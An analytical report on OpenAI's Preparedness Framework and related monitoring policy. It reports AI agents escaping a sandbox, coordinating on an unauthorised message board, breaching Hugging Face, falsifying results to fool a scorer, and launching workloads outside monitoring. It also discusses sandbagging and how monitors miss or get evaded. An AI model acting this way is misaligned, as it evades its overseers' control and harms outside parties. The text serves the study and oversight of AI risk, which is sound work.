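OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of the framework's criteria.

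| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Harms that nobody can yet explain |
| Measurable | OpenAI has, or could build, tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Capabilities with no good test |
| Severe | A plausible threat model reaches the level of harm above | Smaller harms, however common |
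| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Harms that don't depend on advanced AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible remedy | Harms that society could notice and repair in time |

The "measurable" criterion concerns what a model can do, which OpenAI tests before release, while monitoring covers what the model actually does. OpenAI can measure a model's hacking ability even if nobody would notice a particular hack, so the criterion doesn't limit the framework to detectable failures. But evaluation is also a form of oversight, and the criterion excludes risks that no evaluation can measure, though OpenAI counts evaluations it could build as well as those it has.

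Once OpenAI tracks a capability, its staff write a threat model with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it would open an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, for example, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

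Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the results with scores it set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can accept the result or ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them. The committee makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

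There is a decent case for requiring tracked risks to be measurable. Halting development is expensive, so staff and outsiders need a way to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Without a test, the decision to halt could rest on the sort of unexplained judgement that GAO criticised at the NRC.

Even a good measurement can come too late. OpenAI would rate a model Critical for self-improvement if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI progress had run at five times the 2024 rate for several months, with each new generation of model taking about four weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calculates that at least three generations would pass before OpenAI could confirm that rate. By then the company would be applying its safeguards to a much more capable model than the one that had crossed the threshold, though he acknowledges that the speed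 measure is only a backstop.

### The second list

OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet all its criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. Some need more research before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for all of them and gives a potential response for each.

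| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently on evaluations than in real conditions | Find a way to get its real performance, or use a conservative upper bound |
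| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Move the capability to the tracked list |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with oversight models or sabotage safeguards | Require the argument for its safeguards to withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone to create a radiological threat or speed up a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

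A failure that is hard to observe can still affect a decision, as OpenAI's response to sandbagging shows. Suppose a score of 60 per cent on a biology test suggests that a model has reached High, and a new model scores 35. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it might train the model to try harder, raising the score to 50. It might then allow for any remaining underperformance and assume a true score of 65. OpenAI would treat the model as High even though no test had shown this. The uncertainty makes the assessment more cautious, much as an undetectable fault gets a higher score in FMEA.

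However, OpenAI has to suspect sandbagging first. If the model underperformed convincingly, the score of 35 would stand and count as evidence that the model was safe. This is a realistic worry, because the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged almost none of Astra's deliberate underperformance. The response to undermining safeguards has the same weakness, because it applies to a capability or tendency that OpenAI has "discovered".

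Mowshowitz thinks developers should always assume that a model may be sandbagging. He also wants OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the Research Categories even where it has no test, to judge those levels qualitatively, and to treat a model as High if OpenAI suspects it is. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they use a worst-case estimate to keep a known but unmodelled risk in the assessment.

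OpenAI already applies a version of this rule to capability thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written to meet legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible for ambiguous results, but it doesn't help much with sandbagging, because a deliberately low score looks like a good reason to rule the threshold out.

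The framework therefore still includes the Research Categories, but as a much weaker second tier. Unlike tracked capabilities, they have no defined thresholds and no undertaking to halt development, and OpenAI calls the responses only "potential". Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the stronger emphasis on autonomous replication and safeguard evasion. Mowshowitz strongly disliked finding autonomy and replication on the weaker list, because he thought models were already close to being able to replicate.

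Outside assessors may now find some of what OpenAI's own tests miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations extensive access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

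Version 1 of the framework also had a category for "unknown unknowns", which version 2 dropped. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to add such risks once somebody has identified them, whereas the category was meant to take them seriously beforehand. Engineers wouldn't have known what to do with a category that had no test or threshold. But nuclear and spacecraft engineers have dealt with unknown risks by leaving a safety margin, which doesn't require them to name the cause. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but doesn't say how large they are.

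### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion is a clearer case of exclusion. Version 1 tracked it, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. It appears on neither list in version 2.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI argues that many of these problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which criterion they fail.

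Mowshowitz's best guess is "instantaneous or irremediable". He accepts that a company can worry less about a harm that people could repair after it starts, but he objects that persuasion could stop people from wanting to repair it. A model at the old Critical level could also convince the people assessing it that it wasn't especially persuasive, which would disable the oversight meant to catch the harm.

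This argument is strong for extreme persuasive ability but weaker for ordinary political propaganda, which OpenAI's investigators can look for. The restrictions on campaigning apply to customers, so they do little about a model that persuades its users or developers of something false without being asked. The Model Spec covers the model's own behaviour, but it helps only if the model follows it. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 to include human agency among its core values, and said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The exclusion partly meets the standards that apply to browser security. It is public, but the company's other policies cover only part of the threat.

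### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A requirement can also lapse because it depends on a capability that is hard to measure. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI should therefore have had safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them for this model. Nolan (2026) recounts both positions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*.

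The disagreement is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cybersecurity model and attaches no further condition. In the adjacent column, which describes the risk, OpenAI explains that, in conjunction with "a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model's ability to bypass OpenAI's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

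The critics read the requirement as written, so a High rating is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI reads it together with the description of the risk, so the safeguards apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because safeguards against a model acting alone are less urgent if it can't do so for long. The framework's response to long-range autonomy also combines it with a High or Critical rating. But that response covers every tracked area, so it would still extend the safeguards to biology and self-improvement even if cybersecurity alone already required them.

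The critics' reading fits the text better. An appendix lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, supported by evaluations. A lack of autonomy therefore looks like one way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it. Mowshowitz read the table this way when version 2 came out, about ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside analysis, also describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

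The two readings put the burden of proof in different places. On the critics' reading, OpenAI must show that the model can't act autonomously, and the safeguards still apply if its tests are poor. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards don't apply until the model demonstrates autonomy, which it is less likely to do if the tests are poor. OpenAI was therefore using long-range autonomy, a capability it didn't yet track, to decide whether a tracked capability required safeguards. It had put long-range autonomy among the Research Categories because its threat model for that risk wasn't mature enough.

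The argument resumed in July 2026 after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, reportedly operating independently for days. The founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the original complaint, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He also thought they had reached the Critical threshold, but had some doubt because it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in the breach qualified. Although the capability was measurable and OpenAI was tracking it, the meaning of the threshold was evidently still unsettled.

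### A wider list for regulators

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws on advanced AI, including California's, and with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI describes the framework as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to those obligations, but it covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out or puts on the weaker list.

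| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Left to other company policies | Included, but with no levels set out |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy and replication in Research Categories | One category with three tiers |
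| Evading oversight | Research Category with no thresholds | Part of the definition of the upper two loss-of-control tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Included with biological and chemical risks, with threat models still under research |

The loss-of-control tiers assign a higher risk rating when oversight fails. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring the model and its chain of thought can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. A threat model restricted to detectable failures would instead exclude these risks.

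OpenAI may find it harder to establish that a model has reached Tier 3, since a model that evaded detection well would also hide the evidence. Asking a model to evade its monitors, as OpenAI did with Astra, can reveal the ability before the model uses it unprompted. But a capable model could underperform on that test too. The phrase "or rule out" helps because OpenAI could assign the tier when it lost confidence in its monitors, without catching the model evading them. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from those related to self-improvement.

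Harmful manipulation is a better example of how developers treat a risk that has no mature measurement. OpenAI includes it but says its work on how to assess manipulation is still in the early stages. The company currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three categories: cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluations before release.

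OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that a risk can stay on the list for the Code before anyone has a good way to measure it. But one company's summary of its own compliance is weak evidence of how much assessment the Code requires. Listing manipulation doesn't yet have much practical effect, because OpenAI sets no level of persuasive ability that would stop a release. Monitoring after release may also miss cases, since people whose minds were changed by a model may see nothing to report.

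Developers copy parts of each other's frameworks, so one company's omissions can spread. OpenAI's criteria draw partly on Meta's framework, and Mowshowitz traces the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" to Meta, whose use of it he had already criticised. Like Anthropic, OpenAI ties specific safeguards to each risk as models become more capable. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that other companies' similar frameworks didn't include it either, so the change removed one of the few differences he had admired.

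He also compares OpenAI's safeguards with Google's approach to safety. Google considers malicious users, misaligned models, mistakes, and dangers from several AI systems interacting, while OpenAI's framework has separate safeguards only for the first two. The coding agent's mistaken deletion of a live database fits neither of those two categories, though some of OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, such as limiting a model's credentials, would still reduce the damage.

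### The replacement that OpenAI announced

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that outside organisations would take part in the revision.

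OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring, which examines activations, mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required. The rule still depends on judging capability correctly, but it covers a class of models, so an error about one of them matters less.

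It is unclear who is responsible for the rewrite. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement by early November 2026. In version 2, it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing major training runs. The paper did not say whether the new framework would replace the Preparedness Framework.

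On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives a definition of Critical that closely matches the one in version 2, which suggests that the 2025 thresholds still applied.

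OpenAI has also proposed using monitorability to decide how capable models may become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. At the lowest limit, the proof would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A developer that couldn't observe its model well enough would not be allowed to take it past that limit.

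The proposal still needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If regulators relied on perplexity alone, a model could stay below the limit while becoming more dangerous through better reasoning.

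## What happens to AI failures left unmonitored

A developer can correct only the failures it finds, so after each round of corrections, a larger share of the remaining failures are ones its oversight can't detect. This is the main argument against restricting a threat model to detectable failures, because the developer would see the improvement without noticing that the remaining failures are increasingly undetectable.

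### A toy model of selective correction

Suppose a model has 100 failures, and the developer's monitor can detect 90 of them. In each of two rounds, the developer removes 80 per cent of the detectable failures that remain. That leaves 18 detectable failures after the first round. After the second, an average of 3.6 remain, along with all 10 that the monitor can't detect.

Observable failures have fallen by 96 per cent, but total failures have fallen by only 86 per cent, from 100 to 13.6. Unobservable failures now make up 74 per cent of the total, up from 10 per cent. The corrections were clearly worth making. But a developer with a narrow threat model would report the 96 per cent fall and might keep improving the same monitor, even though a perfect third round would remove only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

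Some corrections might also hide a failure instead of removing it. Suppose a tenth of the corrections in each round do this. The developer corrects 72 failures in the first round, and 7.2 of them become unobservable. In the second round it corrects 14.4, and 1.4 become unobservable. Observable failures still fall by 96 per cent, but 18.6 of the 22.2 remaining failures, or 84 per cent, are now unobservable.

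OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed in experiments that training against a monitor can have this effect, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain. During some training of recent models, OpenAI accidentally let the AI graders that help to set rewards read the chain of thought. It presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. The tenth in the toy model is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower.

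A hidden failure may also do more damage than a visible one, because nobody gets an alert in time to limit it. If a tenth of corrections hide the failure, and a hidden failure does more than ten times the harm of a visible one, the corrections do more harm than good. Below that ratio they still help, though by less than it appears from the monitor.

### Assumptions that drive the result

The rise to 74 per cent depends on the assumption that corrections don't affect unobservable failures. Sometimes one cause produces both observable and unobservable failures. Suppose the coding agent's training rewarded finishing quickly, so it cheats on tests and does slightly careless work on tasks that are hard to check. If the company changes the reward, both problems may shrink, even though its monitor can detect only the cheating.

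| What each round does to unobservable failures | Observable failures left | Unobservable failures left | Fall in all failures | Unobservable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 10 | 86% | 74% |
| Adds a tenth of the corrected failures | 3.6 | 18.6 | 78% | 84% |
| Removes half | 3.6 | 2.5 | 94% | 41% |
| Removes 80% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 96% | 10% |

The monitor gives the same reading in all four cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies. The developer would need a method that uses a different signal, such as a white-box audit or a test to which it already knew the right answer.

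Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in July 2026. He argued that learning from failures in use can work if the developer finds the underlying problem, but is dangerous if the developer just patches each new symptom.

It can be hard to tell which of these a developer has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured and that OpenAI noticed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole runs. The new evaluations can show whether those failures have stopped, but they are much weaker evidence about related failures that nobody noticed, which the alignment training may or may not have fixed.

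The result also changes if the developer uses its monitor only to block harmful actions and never to train or select models. Unobservable failures still cause a growing share of the harm that gets through, but no training pressure turns visible failures into hidden ones. The toy model also counts every failure equally. A share of 74 per cent doesn't matter much if the ten unobservable failures are trivial, and if one of them could cause a catastrophe, it would have mattered just as much when the share was 10 per cent.

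### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face breach

The toy model assumes that the developer looks for every failure its monitor could observe. OpenAI did not do this before its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox that should have isolated the agents from the internet and from one another.

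OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor every training run or other run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident.

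This was a reasonable way to ration monitoring if the sandbox worked, because an agent that can't reach anything important is less dangerous than one editing the company's code. But OpenAI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied heavily on the sandbox where it wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning.

There were signs of trouble long before July, as the company's blog post and OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) show.

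| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI now says that some early signs should have led to a faster response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
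| July 5 | A security alert followed the failure of a shared service that the agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline and restricted access; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents breached Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the evaluations and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

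The alert that started the decisive investigation came 68 days after the first note. Part of the delay occurred because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the evaluations. But people had seen the message board in May, and responders connected it to the evaluation in June. Those failures were missed because nobody with the authority to act understood what they meant. The leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was.

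OpenAI later searched its training records and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Some of the cheating earned a reward, so training reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour, but it hasn't shown what the model would have done without that training.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the overall rate could have concluded that nothing was changing.

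These findings suggest that the toy model may underestimate failures that nobody corrects. It keeps their number at ten, but training can make them more common if they help the AI earn rewards. If they doubled each round, there would be 40 at the end, or 92 per cent of the total, and the monitor would still show a 96 per cent improvement.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort. OpenAI could have used its record of unsolved tasks to decide where monitoring was most needed.

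The failures in this incident were observable. The agents often described what they were doing in their chains of thought, and their messages and network activity left records. OpenAI left some of these failures unmonitored and missed the importance of others. We can't estimate from this incident how many failures a running monitor would have missed, or how serious they would have been.

The incident also counts against limiting the scope to what monitors flag today, which would have excluded much of this behaviour. A broader scope, covering whatever a monitor could flag if it ran everywhere, would have included it. Supporters of the broader scope can fairly argue that OpenAI's mistake was failing to apply it.

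### What outside investigators could check

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how it explained the incident. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

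They confirmed that the agents had coordinated on a large scale. Roughly 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's claim that the research model was the main driver.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's blog post also discusses this belief, which was wrong. The difference matters because a monitor designed to catch agents looking up answers might not recognise an agent investigating how the evaluation is scored.

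The investigation can't confirm the most important claims about oversight. OpenAI limited its scope to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the accuracy of OpenAI's own report. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which fits the company's timeline but also comes from OpenAI.

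Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the examples they found were small tests, apparently part of an effort to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the same attempts.

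Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently successful tampering might not be detectable from a transcript at all, which is the closest the incident comes to an unobservable failure. They think it unlikely that they missed tampering on that scale, because they would have expected to see intermediate cases between the small tests and a complete cover-up. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the agents would have improved gradually and left evidence along the way.

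The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have detected one.

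### How much OpenAI monitored before and after

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a separate three-week exercise by METR and Redwood staff, done partly to estimate how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity its misalignment monitors covered. They examined the system as it stood on and before July 21 and found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed in its production safeguards.

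Estimates of OpenAI's monitoring coverage depended on which activity they counted. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2 per cent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API, the estimate was about 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The Codex figure alone would have made OpenAI's coverage look almost complete.

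An accurate figure for the share of traffic monitored can still mislead, because failures aren't spread evenly. If a perfect monitor reads 94 per cent of an organisation's traffic, but half of the serious failures occur in the other 6 per cent, it will catch only half of them. An unmonitored evaluation full of impossible hacking tasks could easily contain far more than its share of serious failures.

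OpenAI expanded its monitoring in stages while it tightened its sandboxes and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. In August, it introduced new monitoring requirements for Astra and other highly capable models. OpenAI also changed its response to alerts, so that staff should pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, a similar alert in June might have stopped the evaluation if the system had given it the highest priority.

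In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1. Unlike in June, the alert led to a prompt response.

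Monitoring coverage can shrink without management deciding to reduce it. In October, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had launched workloads without monitoring (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI plans to require a safety case for how each type of workload is monitored and to shut down any workload that falls short. Developers therefore have to keep checking that their monitors are running, including on work that their own agents start.

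OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments with tools. That is much wider coverage than in July, but some settings remain unmonitored, and what the models can do in those settings matters more than how many there are.

### Testing monitors on a known incident

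OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the expanded system. OpenAI tested it by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

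The replay is useful for checking that OpenAI has fixed a known problem, and it would have been alarming if the new monitors had missed the incident. But they were fairly likely to catch it, because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and, in its August analysis, had used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. No independent validation of the replay has been published, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

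The replay provides much weaker evidence about unknown failures. Two monitors could both catch 99 per cent of incidents like the Hugging Face breach, even if one caught 99 per cent of other serious failures and the other only 10 per cent. Both would almost certainly pass the replay, so the developer couldn't tell from a pass which monitor it had.

The incident was also an easy case in one respect, because the agents often wrote openly about their plans. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even when they were trying to falsify their actions. Besides, developers can only replay incidents they have discovered, which excludes the failures they most need to know about.

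A replay doesn't test how people respond, either. OpenAI received an alert on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. The claim that responders would have stopped the breach depends on the new rules working under pressure.

The September alert is better evidence, because it came from a live event and a person acted on it. But it was another case of a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, so it resembled the incident OpenAI had prepared for. Any similar escape that the monitor missed would also have no detection time, so the 15-minute figure can't account for it.

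OpenAI screens much of its traffic with activation probes, which pass anything suspicious to another AI model for review. It is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

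A failure that the probes miss has a 5 per cent chance of entering the random sample if it happens only once. The chance that the sample includes at least one case rises to about 51 per cent if the failure happens 14 times, and about 95 per cent if it happens 59 times. The sample will therefore probably include a common failure but miss a rare catastrophe. The reviewer also has to recognise the failure from the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it leaves no sign in any of these, it could appear in the sample every day without being flagged.

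## Limiting harm from failures that cannot be detected

If a failure leaves no recognisable sign, engineers can't tell how often it happens in real use, whether a change has made it rarer or when they have fixed it. A team might therefore conclude that listing such a failure is pointless, because nobody can test for it or act on it, and that they should spend their time on problems they can solve.

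The objection is fair for monitors, but many safeguards work without detecting anything. Withholding the database credentials from the coding agent protects the data whether the agent would have deleted it through malice, confusion or a flaw nobody has thought of. The company can test whether the agent can reach the database, even though it can't test for a flaw it doesn't know about.

Developers can respond to undetectable failures by limiting what a system can damage, removing faults without finding them, combining safeguards that fail for different reasons, or holding back systems that people can't oversee. Each response depends on assumptions that may be false.

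### Limiting access and stakes

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes a useful ideal, a low-stakes setting in which a few of the system's decisions can never matter much. The developer then cares only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to misbehave, the developer can correct it before the damage adds up.

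Suppose a company lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $100 each, with a limit of 1,000 a day. The company can't lose more than $100,000 a day, however the agent fails. If auditors who would recognise any bad refund check the accounts every 30 days, the company can lose at most $3 million before someone notices. The company can work this out without knowing what might go wrong or how likely it is, and can then decide whether the limits are low enough.

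The size of the loss depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad refunds. If the agent sends one refund in a hundred to the wrong person, the company loses $1,000 a day, or $30,000 between audits. If the auditors can't recognise the bad refunds, the loss reaches $365,000 after a year and keeps growing. Low stakes for each decision therefore don't guarantee a low total. Christiano's argument has the same limit. He sets aside rare disasters to concentrate on giving the system a good training signal, but someone can only provide that signal if they can tell good decisions from bad ones. The coding agent's many small shortfalls would go unnoticed in a low-stakes setting.

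The stakes also have to be low for all copies of a system combined. Christiano's condition rules out AI systems that could jointly corrupt their training or seize resources before anyone retrained them. Limiting what one agent can do protects less when about 700 agents join the same attack, as they did against Hugging Face.

OpenAI relies most on access limits when it is least sure how a model will behave. It wrote on November 18, 2026 that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research stage, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It restricts each model's privileges, uses virtual machines to isolate the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or to contact agents that should be out of reach.

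These exercises partly answer the objection about testing, because OpenAI can check the containment without knowing which failure it will have to contain. But a model that deliberately underperformed as an attacker would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. OpenAI would need to allow for that, as it can when it suspects sandbagging on a capability test.

Containment can also fail because of an ordinary mistake. The Chinese news site IT Home reports that the model that reached the internet in September exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This is fast enough to limit many kinds of damage, but only if someone has a reason to give the order.

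The biggest problem with restricting a model's access is that the model often needs that access to be useful. According to IT Home's summary, once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can let it use the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protection and real-time monitoring, so an undetectable failure that was fairly harmless in training may become dangerous.

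Codex involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes default settings that block network access, which prevents direct uploads of stolen data but also stops the agent from downloading software it needs. The defaults let the agent read files widely, because many programming tools would otherwise break, so it may be able to read passwords stored elsewhere on the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still tamper with software inside its permitted folder that the user later runs outside the sandbox. A company can tighten these settings for sensitive work, but tightening them too far will stop the agent from doing the job.

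### Removing a fault without finding it

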